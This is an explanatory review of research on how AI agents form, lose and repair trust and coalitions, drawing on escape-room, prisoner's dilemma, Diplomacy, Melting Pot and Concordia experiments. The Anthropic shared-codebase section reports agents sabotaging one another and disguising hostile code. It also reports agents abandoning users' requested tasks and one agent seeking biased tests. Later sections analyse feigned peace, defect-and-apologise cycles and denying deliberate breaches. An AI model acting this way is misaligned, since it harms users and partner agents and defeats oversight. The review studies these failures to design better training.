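In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) measured how language models respond to a teammate's failures in a game where checking costs money and relying on a wrong answer can be fatal. Four agents try to escape from a room that opens with a four-part password. Each agent knows the answer to one arithmetic puzzle, and that answer supplies one part of the password. For the other puzzles, it can see which agents have endorsed an answer but not the answer itself.

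In each round, an agent can pass, pay one of its four coins to see another puzzle and solve it, or volunteer a full password. A correct password frees everyone still alive, and a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game kills one agent at random. Agents that escape keep their remaining coins, and the others score zero.

Three of the agents ran on the model under test. The fourth, called D, followed a script that set which games it would get wrong. The other agents had to infer D's failures from conflicting endorsements on D's puzzle or from the death of a volunteer.

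Some models check more than others whatever their partners do, so Chen compared each model with a version of itself that had no memory of earlier games. Chen counts a model as trusting a reliable team if it checks that team less with memory than without. The table shows the average number of checks per game and the share of those checks aimed at D.

| Model | No memory | D always right | D wrong in game 1 only | Share aimed at D: no memory | Share aimed at D: after failure |
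|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 | 24% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 | 24% | 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 | 7% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 | 3% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 | 14% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 | 26% | 22% |

When D was always right, the four larger models cut their checking by roughly 60 to 85 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini cut its checking by about 40 per cent, although the paper is inconsistent about whether that drop was statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash's checking hardly changed.

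Chen concludes that trust recovers more slowly than it forms. Models began checking a partner with a clean record less within a few games. When the partner failed at the start, checking fell gradually, and for most models it did not fall to the same level within the eleven games. Results varied a lot by model. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked about as much as if it knew nothing of the partner's later good conduct, while Sonnet checked no more than it did when the partner had never failed.

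After D failed, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro directed far more of their checks at it, while Opus and Sonnet kept checking the whole team. This matters for repair because checking D shows directly whether it has improved, whereas a model that checks everyone spends most of its coins on agents that never failed.

The timing of D's failures also mattered. When D failed in games 1 and 2, Sonnet aimed 57 per cent of its later checks at D. When D failed in games 1 and 5, the figure was 24 per cent, about the same as after a single failure. For Opus, the shares were 53 and 37 per cent. The total number of checks barely changed, so the timing affected whom the models suspected more than how cautious they were. An agent that only counted failures would have treated both cases alike. One result doesn't fit this trend. Opus aimed only 27 per cent of its checks at D when the failures came in games 4 and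 5, though that average includes the three games before D first failed.

Too little trust lowered survival. Across the scenarios in which D failed, Gemini 2.5 Flash made 5.6 checks a game and its agents survived 44 per cent of the time, while GPT-5.1 made 1.9 checks and its agents survived 84 per cent of the time. Among Flash's agents, 99 per cent of deaths happened because nobody volunteered a password. This result depends heavily on the rule that kills an agent whenever the team hesitates. Cautious models would do better in a game with no deadline.

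Chen ran each model only five times with the reliable partner and ten times with each pattern of failures. D's failures were wrong answers to simple sums, and D gained nothing from them. It could not explain itself, apologise or compensate anyone. The experiment therefore measured how models forgive errors, and shows little about how they would treat a partner that had betrayed them for profit.

LLM agents may react more sharply to a partner that exploits them. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, prompted Gemini agents to share a resource or choose production levels over several rounds, and fitted a mathematical model to the agents' moves and written reasoning. In this model, the weight an agent gives to other players' payoffs drops almost to zero as soon as a partner stops cooperating, and the agent eases its punishment when the partner corrects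 its behaviour. The prompts may explain part of this reaction, since at least one told the agents to punish exploitation.

An agent can also be too slow to withdraw trust. Shah and Pashea (2026), in *Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference*, simulated an agent that keeps a separate measure of confidence for each partner, based on how well it can predict that partner. When a reliable partner suddenly turned on the agent, the agent's built-up confidence could still influence its choices. An environment that rewarded only quick forgiveness could make this delay worse.

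### Apologies and truces in a shared codebase

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which offenders had more chance to make amends. Three copies of a Claude model each had four hours to rewrite the same server software in a different programming language. At first, none knew that the others existed.

With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage one another by shutting down programs, blocking accounts and disguising hostile code as another agent's work. The conflict arose because the agents could not all carry out their instructions, although no agent's instructions were bad in themselves.

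Many agents later stopped and repaired the damage. They apologized in writing, removed their hostile code, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a person to intervene. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon", referring to a background program it had hidden from the others.

Anthropic did 120 runs per model and counted a truce only when all three agents agreed to a resolution. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of its runs. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking out the others or never settled. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, although some settled by force or because all but one agent gave up.

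The explanations probably did much to bring about the truce, because they showed that the apparent attacks came from conflicting orders. An agent that had sabotaged a partner for its own gain would have no such innocent explanation. Three copies of one model may also reach an understanding more easily than agents from rival companies would. A truce on one task doesn't show that the agents would trust each other on the next.

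Agents can do a lot of harm even when the truce rate is very high. In many runs, the Mythos models locked out the other agents, then later reversed this and made peace. A reward based on the final outcome would reward those agents as much as agents that never attacked anybody.

Some truces were also bad for users. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to test which programming language performed best and let the winner take over the software. One agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned what their users had asked for. Training that rewards truces should therefore require agents to consult their users before giving up the task.

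### An environment built for recovery

Coopetition-Gym, a collection of twenty training environments that mix cooperation with competition, includes one devoted to recovery after a crisis, called *RecoveryRace-v0*. Two agents repeatedly decide how much of an endowment of 100 to contribute. Contributions above a baseline of 35 build trust, and those below it damage trust.

Pant and Yu (2026), in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, give the general rule. Trust *T* lies between 0 and 1. After a fully cooperative act, it rises by 0.10 × (1 − *T*). After a full defection, it falls by 0.30 × *T*. If a share *p* of a partner's acts are cooperative, trust rises on average when

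0.10*p*(1 − *T*) > 0.30(1 − *p*)*T*

At *T* = 0.5, this means more than three in four acts must be cooperative. The required share is lower when trust is low and much higher when trust is nearly complete. RecoveryRace also replaces the two rates with 0.08 and 0.35, so at *T* = 0.5 a defection lowers trust about 4.4 times as much as a cooperative act raises it, instead of three times.

| Current trust | Cooperative acts needed, general rates | Cooperative acts needed, RecoveryRace rates |
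|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 50% | 59% |
| 0.50 | 75% | 81% |
| 0.90 | 96% | 98% |

These ratios are assumptions that Pant and Yu built into the software. They base the three-to-one figure on research about people, and an agent trained under it will learn to suit that figure whether or not real partners behave this way. Chen's models differed in their rates of recovery.

RecoveryRace starts with trust at 0.25 and asks the agents to raise it to 0.90 within 150 steps. It also keeps a separate measure of reputation damage, which starts at 0.50, and trust can never exceed 1 minus that damage. The damage shrinks by 1 per cent of its current value each step. The documentation estimates that the ceiling needs about 40 steps to reach 0.90, but the printed rule gives a much longer time:

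0.50 × 0.99<sup>*t*</sup> ≤ 0.10, so *t* ≥ 161

After 150 steps of perfect cooperation, the maximum would be only 0.889. If the software follows the printed rule, agents cannot reach the target, so a designer should check whether it does before using the environment.

Pant and Yu trained 16 learning algorithms on all twenty environments. In the group of five trust environments that includes RecoveryRace, the best method that trained each agent separately earned an average return of 65,368, compared with 60,792 for the best method that shared information between agents during training. Returns averaged over five environments don't show whether agents in RecoveryRace rebuilt trust or earned well without it.

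The agents in RecoveryRace also have few ways to make amends. They can contribute more, but they cannot apologise, explain or pay compensation, and old reputation damage fades at the same speed however generous they are. In this environment, an agent could learn to be patient and avoid another breach, but it would need actions that address the harm directly to learn repair more fully.

### What an apology has to cost

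Experiments on people suggest what those actions should include. Maurice Schweitzer, John Hershey and Eric Bradlow found in 2006 that people could regain trust by consistently acting in a trustworthy way, and that a promise to change sped up the recovery. If the offender had also lied, trust never fully recovered, even with a promise, an apology and good conduct afterwards.

In 2004, Peter Kim and colleagues found that apologies repaired trust better than denials after failures of competence, but denials worked better after accusations of dishonesty. Apologies also worked better when later evidence confirmed guilt, and denials when it showed innocence. An agent rewarded whenever its partner trusted it again might therefore learn to deny deliberate breaches, especially if its partner could not check.

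Language models can write a convincing apology with almost no effort. If a partner returns to cooperation whenever it receives one, an agent can defect and apologise in every round, earning 3 points each time while its partner gets nothing. If the partner instead requires one cooperative round after each apology, the agent can alternate between defecting and cooperating. It then averages 2.5 points per round, still more than the 2 points from always cooperating, while its partner averages 1. Reward training would therefore favour repeatedly defecting and apologising over never breaking trust.

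Restitution can make the cycle unprofitable. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that defects against a cooperator gains 1 point, and the victim loses 2. If the offender then gives the victim 2 points, the victim is fully compensated and the offender ends up 1 point worse off than if it had cooperated. But if the victim notices only half of the defections, the offender transfers an average of 1 point per defection and does as well as if it had cooperated.

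Returning exactly what was taken is too weak a deterrent when one side's gain equals the other's loss. An agent that steals 20 points and returns them when caught has lost nothing. The compensation, like the penalty for lying in a negotiation, has to be large enough to offset the gains from breaches that nobody notices. Whether a breach is noticed may also depend on the victim. In another test by Anthropic, one of an agent's four sources of information lied at varying rates. Mythos 5 made the right choice about 85 per cent of the time even when the source lied often, while accuracy for the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent.

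A high penalty for every breach would also encourage agents to hide honest mistakes. The designer can avoid this by reducing the penalty when the offender admits the breach. Suppose an agent gains 20 points by stealing and loses 25 if it admits the theft. If it hides the theft, it has a four-in-five chance of being caught and losing 40. The average penalty for hiding the theft is therefore 32 points, so the agent does better to confess, but on average it loses points by stealing either way. If the software can identify accidental breaches, the penalty for them could be closer to the actual loss.

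Even costly repair should not restore full trust at once. The victim can offer small stakes first and raise them as good conduct continues, which limits what an insincere offender can take. The victim should also remember earlier breaches when it judges a new apology. In Chen's results, Sonnet and Opus singled out D less when its failures were far apart, so an agent trained against such partners might learn to space out its betrayals to avoid suspicion.

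### Training repair without rewarding betrayal

None of the studies described here trained a language model to repair trust. Chen and Anthropic tested models that were already trained, and the small networks in Coopetition-Gym could try to repair trust only through their contributions. There is good evidence that some models can apologise and make peace, but not that practice in a game would make them better at it.

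A reward for repairing trust must also penalize the breach. Suppose a breach lowers trust from 0.8 to 0.4 and an apology restores it to 0.8. If the agent earns a bonus equal to each rise in trust but no penalty for a fall, it gains 0.4 each time it breaches and apologizes. Subtracting an equal amount for each fall brings the total to zero. The agent could still profit from what it took in the breach, so the game's own payoffs must make the breach unprofitable.

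The environment should also create some breaches by accident, for example by occasionally changing an agent's move or losing its message. This gives agents practice at repair without teaching them to cause the damage first. The software would record which breaches were deliberate, but the victims would have to judge for themselves. Some partners should make sincere amends, while others apologise and offend again. An agent that met only one kind of partner would learn to accept every apology or none.

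Copies of one model are not enough to provide this variety. Anthropic found that agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, even though they could talk. Such a breach has no separate victim and offender, so it offers no practice in forgiving a partner or making amends.

A developer could test whether the training worked by training two copies of a model in the same game and giving only one of them ways to apologise to its partners and compensate them. The developer should count how often each copy deliberately betrays its partners, as well as how often it restores cooperation after an accidental breach. If the copy that could apologise and compensate restored cooperation more often but also betrayed its partners more often, it would have learned to use repair to reduce the consequences of betrayal.

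## What would a coalition-formation environment need?

Adding a third agent to the game lets a victim that refuses to forgive work with the new agent instead, leaving the offender with nothing. Agents now have to choose their partners, and each one risks exclusion. An agent's bargaining power then depends on how easily the others can replace it.

### Dividing what a coalition earns

Game theorists give each possible coalition *C* a value *v*(*C*), the total its members can secure by working together. The core is the set of ways to divide the whole group's value that give every subgroup *C* at least *v*(*C*), so that no subgroup would gain by leaving. A player's marginal contribution is the amount by which a group's value rises when that player joins. The Shapley value gives each player its average marginal contribution over every order in which the players could join one at a time.

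Suppose A has three votes, B has two and C has one, and a coalition needs four votes to win 100 points.

| Order of joining | Votes after each player joins | Player who brings the total to four |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3, 5, 6 | B |
| A, C, B | 3, 4, 6 | C |
| B, A, C | 2, 5, 6 | A |
| B, C, A | 2, 3, 6 | A |
| C, A, B | 1, 4, 6 | A |
| C, B, A | 1, 3, 6 | A |

A completes the coalition in four of the six orders, and B and C in one each, so the Shapley value gives A 2/3 of the points and B and C 1/6 each. The core gives A all 100 points. If C had even 10 points, A and B could drop C and share the full 100, and A and C could likewise drop B if B had any points. B's extra vote makes no difference, because A needs only one partner and can win with either B or C.

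If all three players instead have one vote each and any two can win, no division of the 100 points is stable. If A and B take 50 each, C can offer A 60 and keep 40. B then has nothing, so it offers C 50, which leaves A out, and A can make an offer of its own. To prevent this, every pair would need to hold at least 100 points. Adding up the three pairs counts each player twice, so the players would need at least 150 points in total, and there are only 100. The core is therefore empty, although the Shapley value still gives each player a third.

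A coalition game with very unequal weights can be equivalent to one with equal weights. Bachrach, Everett and colleagues (2020), in *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a 100-seat parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties can form a majority, so the Shapley value is the same for all three.

A designer may therefore have no single right outcome to reward. Rewarding agents for reaching the core would teach A to take everything in the first game and give no guidance in the second. Rewarding them for matching the Shapley value would penalise two equal players for agreeing on 50 points each, though both prefer that to the 33 the Shapley value gives them. Learners that pursue only their own points may also cycle, each undercutting the latest deal. Bachrach and colleagues warn that this can happen with agents like theirs,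 so a training run that never settles is not necessarily faulty.

### Agents that learned to form teams

Bachrach and colleagues at DeepMind trained small neural networks to negotiate in groups of five. Each agent had a random weight, averaging about 6, and a team needed a total weight of at least 15 to earn the reward. In a game called Propose-Accept, a randomly chosen agent proposed a team and a way to split the reward among its members. If everyone on the team accepted, the deal was binding, the game ended and the other agents got nothing. If anyone refused, the game either moved to a new round, with a proposer again chosen at random, or ended with no reward for anyone.

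The agents trained for 500,000 games on 150 sets of weights, then played with sets they had not seen. On average, each took about 20 per cent of the reward. In the same positions, a hand-written bot that sought a share proportional to its weight took 17.8 per cent, and one that used Shapley values took 18.5 per cent. The bots were simple, and Bachrach and colleagues accept that better ones might beat the trained agents.

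The agents' average shares came close to their Shapley values, but this doesn't mean they had learned to be fair. Suppose three equal players use the same rules, with 100 points at stake and a 90 per cent chance of another round after a refusal. Each expects 33.3 points from a new round, so refusing an offer is worth 30. A selfish proposer gives one partner 30, keeps 70 and leaves the third player with nothing. Because the proposer changes at random, each player averages 33.3 points over many games, exactly its Shapley value, even though every deal is lopsided.

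When some agents had much more bargaining power than others, the trained agents divided the reward more equally than the Shapley value predicted. Telling them everyone's Shapley value made no difference, and a small network trained only to predict these values from the weights did so accurately. The more equal split therefore probably didn't come from agents misjudging their own strength. Bachrach and colleagues suspect it came from the difficulty of learning while all the other agents are changing too.

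The researchers then moved the negotiation to a grid, where agents formed a team by standing on the same coloured patch and stating how much they wanted. Average shares again followed the Shapley value. But when the heaviest agent started far from the patches, its share dropped sharply, because the others had time to agree before it arrived. The Shapley value depends only on which teams can win, so it doesn't reflect advantages that come from the negotiating rules. A designer who uses it as a benchmark has to check that all agents get a similar chance to negotiate.

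Later work has applied the Shapley value to language models, mainly to divide credit. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes Shapley-Coop, a 2025 system in which agents estimate how much each member contributed. The system takes the group's membership as given, so the agents get no practice at choosing partners.

### When allies have to trust each other

Players in Propose-Accept did not need to trust each other because their deals were binding. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) studies alliances without binding deals. The total payoff in these games is fixed, so the whole group cannot gain by cooperating, but two players can gain at a third's expense. An alliance dilemma arises when two potential allies face a social dilemma between themselves, given what the third player is doing.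 Hughes and colleagues generated 1,000 simple three-player games at random and found an alliance dilemma in 54 per cent of them.

Agents were trained in a three-player game called Gifting. Each player starts with five chips and, on its turn, must either give one to another player or throw one away. Whoever holds the most chips at the end wins 1 point, and players who tie for first place share it. If everyone throws their chips away, each gets 1/3. If two players swap chips, they get 1/2 each and the third gets nothing. But a player who accepts a chip and gives nothing back can win the whole point.

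With ordinary reinforcement learning, all three agents learned to discard their chips. When a bot replaced one agent and copied the moves of another, the copied agent learned to give chips. As in the two-player games described earlier, the learner could take advantage of existing reciprocity but not start it.

Hughes and colleagues then let pairs of agents sign software-enforced contracts about their next moves. When only two of the three agents could sign contracts, they reliably shut out the third. When all three could sign, they competed for partners and their rewards swung up and down during training. Agents that signed more contracts tended to finish with more chips.

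Another version let agents break their contracts. An agent had six time steps to do what it had promised and lost 1 point if it failed. Early in training, agents act almost at random and break most of their promises, so they learn never to sign. To prevent this, the researchers made the agents propose a randomly chosen contract at least half the time during training. At first the agents used contracts to agree not to give each other anything. Later they learned to exchange gifts, though they gave less than under enforced contracts.

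In Gifting, each contract joins two of the three players. The allies' combined reward rises from 2/3 to 1, and the third player loses the 1/3 they gain. Christoffersen and colleagues later used contracts that covered every player in a game.

### Diplomacy, with and without a winner

Much of the later research on alliances uses Diplomacy, a board game from 1959 in which seven players control European powers. Players move military units to capture supply centres, and the first to hold 18 wins. In the full version, they exchange private messages before each move, but no rule makes them keep their promises. An attack often needs a neighbour's help, so players have to persuade rivals who know their ally may betray them later.

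*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) describes Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022, as the first agent to play the full version of Diplomacy at a human level, and says that high-quality data from human games was critical to building it. Meta's Diplodocus, also from 2022, played the version without messages, where moves are the only way to signal an intention. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the professional player Zijlstra recalls playing Austria in a game where Diplodocus played Italy. Early on, Diplodocus entered one of Austria's home centres, which players often treat as an act of war, and it still finished in an extremely strong position.

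Standard Diplomacy is a poor environment for teaching lasting cooperation. Unless players agree to a draw, only one can win, so allies eventually have to turn on each other. A player's gains also come entirely from the other players, so the group's total score cannot show whether they cooperated well.

Mukobi and colleagues changed the rules to reward peace. Each winter, a player earns one welfare point for every supply centre it holds beyond its number of military units. A player with six centres and six units earns nothing. If it disbands four units, it earns four points a year but becomes easier to attack. The game lasts a fixed number of years, nobody wins outright, and each player tries to collect as many points as possible.

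A proof for a simplified map with at least six players shows that general disarmament can be an equilibrium and that everyone does better when it comes earlier. It lasts only if the other players would rearm together against an attacker. Disarming two years before the end doesn't work, because an attacker can seize undefended centres before the others can respond. The game also includes a bargaining problem, because when two players border the same unclaimed centre, each prefers the peace settlement that gives it the centre.

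When copies of one model played each other, GPT-4 earned the most welfare, followed by Claude 2, while many of the other models did no better than random play. The models also captured fewer centres from one another than under the standard rules. But they were easy to exploit. The researchers built an agent that negotiated and disarmed like GPT-4 until the others were weak, switched to a policy trained for conquest, and returned to peace near the end to collect points. A single such agent did better and left the others worse off. The others kept disarming beside this aggressive neighbour and describing its attacks as peaceful.

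These models are old, and each setting had only five games, or one for each set of exploiters. But agents trained by self-play on summed rewards had the same weakness, so some training games should include an agent that behaves well until its partners disarm.

More recent tests suggest that skill at moving units doesn't guarantee skill at forming alliances. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), each model played France 20 times against six copies of a smaller model. Without messages, OpenAI's o3 scored 3.1 points higher than Moonshot AI's open model Kimi-K2. With messages, its lead shrank to 0.65 points, which was not statistically significant. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) found that o1, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, held far fewer supply centres when players could negotiate, while some other models did about as well or slightly better.

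*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines how language models' diplomatic messages change as they train on such games. Two of its hypotheses are that agents make more explicit offers to trade favours, and that they increasingly build alliances with "us vs them" language about a common enemy. If later tests confirm the second hypothesis, agents would be learning to form coalitions by finding somebody to oppose.

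Other projects use coalition talks without aiming to teach agents to reach better coalitions. *Digital Pantheon* (2026) fine-tunes agents to represent Belgian political parties and compares the government programme they negotiate with the one the real parties adopted, to test whether the simulation is realistic. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) has Gemma 4 models play Welfare Diplomacy in different languages to study the quality of translation between those languages.

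### How stable are language-model coalitions?

Guo and colleagues tested coalitions of language models in a hedonic game, where each agent cares only about which group it belongs to. They used two copies each of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, each with scores for mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. A group's value is the average of its best score in each skill, minus a coordination penalty of 0.15 × *k*<sup>1.3</sup> for *k* members. The members share this value equally.

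In each episode, the six agents started in some arrangement of groups, and one agent could move per round, for up to 30 rounds. The researchers called the result Nash-stable if no agent said it would rather join another group or work alone. This is a weaker test than the core in one respect, because it doesn't cover several agents leaving together.

Guo and colleagues ran 2,400 episodes, 400 under each of six conditions, without changing any model's weights. Their prompting protocol, Coalition-of-Thought, took an agent through five steps: list the members' abilities, look for gaps and overlaps, estimate each group's performance, consider coordination costs, and state a preference.

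| Method | Stable episodes | Same preference when asked again |
|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 28.3% | |
| Greedy choice of group | 52.1% | 71% |
| Direct question | 41.8% | 64% |
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 58.4% | 74% |
| Majority vote over several lines of reasoning | 62.7% | 79% |
| Coalition-of-Thought | 73.2% | 86% |

Stability fell as groups grew, from 82.3 per cent with four agents to 57.2 per cent with ten. The new protocol also raised accuracy on the questions the groups answered, from 72 per cent with the direct question to 81 per cent.

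The proofs give these results little support. One theorem guarantees a stable arrangement if agents' errors in judging value are less than half the smallest gap between two different payoffs. Guo and colleagues put that limit at about 0.04 and the models' errors at 0.14 to 0.22, and they acknowledge that the guarantee therefore doesn't apply. The true limit looks even lower, because by their formula the first GPT-4 agent gets 0.190 in a pair with one Claude agent and 0.185 with the other, a gap of 0.005.

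A second theorem gives a minimum probability of stability, which Guo and colleagues calculate as 35 per cent. The theorem assumes that the agents decide independently. The calculation uses a figure of 0.90 estimated from the experiment, but the theorem guarantees only 0.38. With 0.38, the minimum falls to about 15 per cent, well below what random grouping achieved.

A more basic problem is that, under the published formula and ability scores, each agent would get between 0.51 and 0.57 by working alone and at most 0.19 in any group. The only stable arrangement would therefore be all six agents working separately, yet the average group had 2.1 members. The experiment seems to measure whether agents stick to their stated preferences, not whether those preferences match their payoffs. An agent that always answered "stay" would look perfectly stable, so a training reward based on this measure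 could teach agents never to leave a bad group.

No one appears to have independently replicated the result yet. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports the same 14.8-point advantage over ordinary step-by-step reasoning for games with 4, 8 and 16 agents. Since the gain is identical even though the games are different, this seems more like a restatement of the first result than a new test of it.

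### Choosing the rules

Agents probably need to start with binding agreements, since they can't learn what a coalition is worth if every early deal collapses. Later games can allow breaches, so that agents learn whom to trust. The larger the penalty for a breach, the less trust they need. In Gifting, betraying an ally can raise an agent's reward from 1/2 to 1, so a penalty of 1 point makes betrayal unprofitable whenever the software catches it. With a penalty below 1/2, whether agents keep the agreement would depend on their reputations or their inclination to cooperate.

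Private talks let an agent make incompatible promises. In the game with three equal votes, A can promise both B and C half the points and decide later which promise to keep. Public offers prevent this, but they let an excluded player see every deal and try to outbid it. An environment could include both private and public talks and record all messages, so that the software can compare what agents promised with what they did.

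Side payments change who has power. The Shapley value and the core, as used here, both assume that members can divide the winnings however they like. If the rules instead require equal shares in the game with three, two and one votes, A gets 50 points with either partner, rather than the 67 that the Shapley value gives it or the 100 it gets in the core. Agents trained only with equal shares would have no reason to learn how to bid for a partner.

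A penalty for switching partners can stop the endless offers among three equal players. If A and B hold 50 points each, C can offer A almost the full 100, so A will stay only if the penalty is at least 50 points. At exactly 50, an even split is the only two-player deal that survives. A penalty of 80 would also protect an 80–20 split, because the partner with 20 would gain less than 80 by leaving. High penalties therefore make coalitions last longer but weaken the main defence against a greedy partner, which is the threat to leave.

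The designer must also decide what excluded agents can do. In Bachrach and colleagues' games, they got nothing and the game ended. An agent that is usually weak would then see few successful deals to learn from, so the designer should vary which agents are weak from game to game. Letting excluded agents form a rival coalition or earn something alone would give them more to do and raise the lowest offer they would accept.

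Exclusion should sometimes waste value, so that agents can learn when to include everyone. Suppose three agents together earn 100 points. If a pair can earn only 60, an equal three-way split is stable, because two agents who left would get 30 each instead of 33.3. If a pair can earn 80, they gain 13.3 points between them by dropping the third agent, who loses 33.3. A reward based only on coalition members' gains would favour dropping the third agent, even though the group loses 20 points. Once a pair can earn more than 66.7, the core is empty, meaning that under any three-way split some pair would do better by leaving. The designer can therefore move between these cases by changing how much a pair can earn.

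## Does cooperation learned in training carry over to new partners and new games?

However widely a designer varies payoffs and rules during training, the agent will later meet partners and situations that the training left out. It may play a familiar game with unfamiliar partners, face a new game with different moves, payoffs or wording, or do real work, where nobody lists the moves or keeps score. Cooperating in one of these cases is weak evidence that the agent will cooperate in the others. For example, an agent that cooperates with any stranger in a fishing game may not notice that a shared computing budget poses the same problem.

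### Private conventions

Agents that score well in self-play can still fail to cooperate with new partners. Suppose two agents each get 1 point if they name the same one of ten symbols. A pair that trains together soon settles on one symbol and scores every time, but a pair from another training run may settle on a different one. If each run picks its symbol at random, agents from different runs match one time in ten and average 0.1 points. Cross-play tests for this failure by pairing agents that did not train together.

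Most conventions are harder to spot than a favourite symbol. For example, agents might always let the same player choose first, or treat a certain opening offer as a sign of good faith. The separately trained agents that settled on different concerts in Bach or Stravinsky had also learned conventions that didn't match.

Cross-play between copies of one language model can still overestimate how well an agent cooperates with strangers, because the copies share habits from their original training. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025), prompted models played a four-player stag hunt, where everyone does best by cooperating but only if the others do too. Without communication, groups of four different models never cooperated, while groups with two models from each of two families cooperated 52.2 per cent of the time. A test of how an agent treats strangers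 therefore needs partners from other developers.

### Melting Pot

DeepMind built Melting Pot to test how small neural networks behave with partners they didn't meet in training. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced the first version, with about 85 test scenarios, and *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to more than 50 games and 250 scenarios.

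Researchers can train a population of agents in a game for as long as they like, then test some of those agents with background players they have never met. In resident mode, the trained agents are the majority, which usually tests whether they keep cooperating when a few players are unfamiliar. In visitor mode, they are the minority and may have to adopt the background players' conventions.

One game has 16 players growing berries, which ripen faster when most plants are the same colour. In one visitor test, four agents that prefer red berries join twelve players that plant green. A red berry is worth twice as much to the visitors, but they are too few to change the majority colour, so they do better by planting green too.

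The main score is the trained agents' average reward. It is usually scaled so that a player moving at random scores 0 and an exploiter, an agent trained on the test itself to maximise its own reward, scores 1.

Agapiou and colleagues trained their agents for a billion steps each, but in several games with unfamiliar players, the agents scored close to a player that chose its actions at random. In one cooking scenario, the random player did better than all of them because it stayed out of the way of the competent background cooks, while the trained agents interfered.

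Agents trained on a shared reward did worse on average than selfish ones. In Clean Up, though, only the shared-reward agents learned to do significantly better than random. Neither reward suited every game, so a good all-round agent would have to adjust how far it pursues its own interest.

The 0-to-1 scale can be misleading. In the game Coins, the random player did so badly that every trained agent appeared to do well, although none had learned to cooperate. Agapiou and colleagues discovered this by watching the agents play.

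### The Concordia contest

Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, analyse a contest that applied the same approach to language models in 2024. Concordia is a text simulator in which a game master decides what happens after each agent says what it wants to do. The contest used five settings:

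- Friends choose a pub, although they prefer different ones and some may be closed.
- Merchants haggle over the price of fruit.
- Workers decide whether to join a strike that succeeds only if enough of them take part.
- Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and must then contribute to it.
- Contestants on a reality show talk and then play small games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted agents. Every agent ran on the same nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. The teams didn't change its weights but wrote code around it, for example to store memories or do calculations. They developed their agents on public scenarios. The organisers then tested the agents on 14 new ones, with different background players and changes to the place, period and number of players. The best agents also played with one another.

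Smith and colleagues rescaled the results so that 0 was the lowest possible score in each scenario and 1 the highest. The average was 0.426, though it approached 0.9 in one scenario. Only five agents did significantly better than a baseline called the rational agent.

Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the skills they expected it to require. Agents scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed most from the baseline on persuasion, while the worst agents were especially weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour. These estimates rest on few scenarios, many of which had several labels, so the effect of any single skill is uncertain.

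Some failures came from the model itself, which lost track of its goal or wrote something irrelevant. Current models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but overfitting is a more lasting concern. Several participants reported much higher scores on the public scenarios than on the hidden ones, which suggests that they had fitted their code to the scenarios they could see. The hidden scenarios changed both the setting and the partners, so we can't tell which change caused the drop. Melting Pot's tests avoid this problem by keeping the game the same and changing only the partners.

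### Can one agent change a group of strangers?

An agent with new partners can adapt to them or try to persuade them to cooperate. *You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested persuasion in the Red-Black Game, in which two teams of five play ten rounds. In each round, teammates speak in turn and then vote on whether their team plays Black (cooperation) or Red (defection). Both teams gain 3 points if both play Black and lose 3 if both play Red. If only one plays Red, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. Points are multiplied by three in round 5, by five in round 8 and by ten in round 10, which makes a late betrayal especially tempting.

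Hsing and colleagues collected examples of a larger model, Kimi-K2, arguing for cooperation and choosing it, then fine-tuned Qwen3-14B to imitate them. The examples came from five stories with similar payoffs, including climate policy and vaccine sharing. The tests used a trade war, a dispute over computer chips and a version with no story.

One fine-tuned agent, called a seed, raised cooperation in a team with four ordinary Qwen agents from 24.8 to 62.2 per cent. With five seeds, cooperation reached 95.6 per cent. When a single seed could announce its vote but not argue for it, cooperation was only 38 per cent, so persuasion probably explains much of the gain. A control agent fine-tuned on general reasoning also raised cooperation, to 41 per cent, so part of the effect may come from adding any different teammate. But teams of only control agents reached 31 per cent.

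Seeds also influenced other model families. One Qwen seed raised cooperation among Llama agents from about 65 to 92 per cent, but its effect on Mistral agents was smaller and less consistent.

The results with three or more seeds are weaker evidence of persuasion, because three votes are already a majority. Teams with three or four silenced seeds produced 50 per cent cooperation and a combined score of zero. This would happen if one team always played Black and the other always played Red. The cooperative team would lose 150 points and the other would gain 150, but the combined score would not show this.

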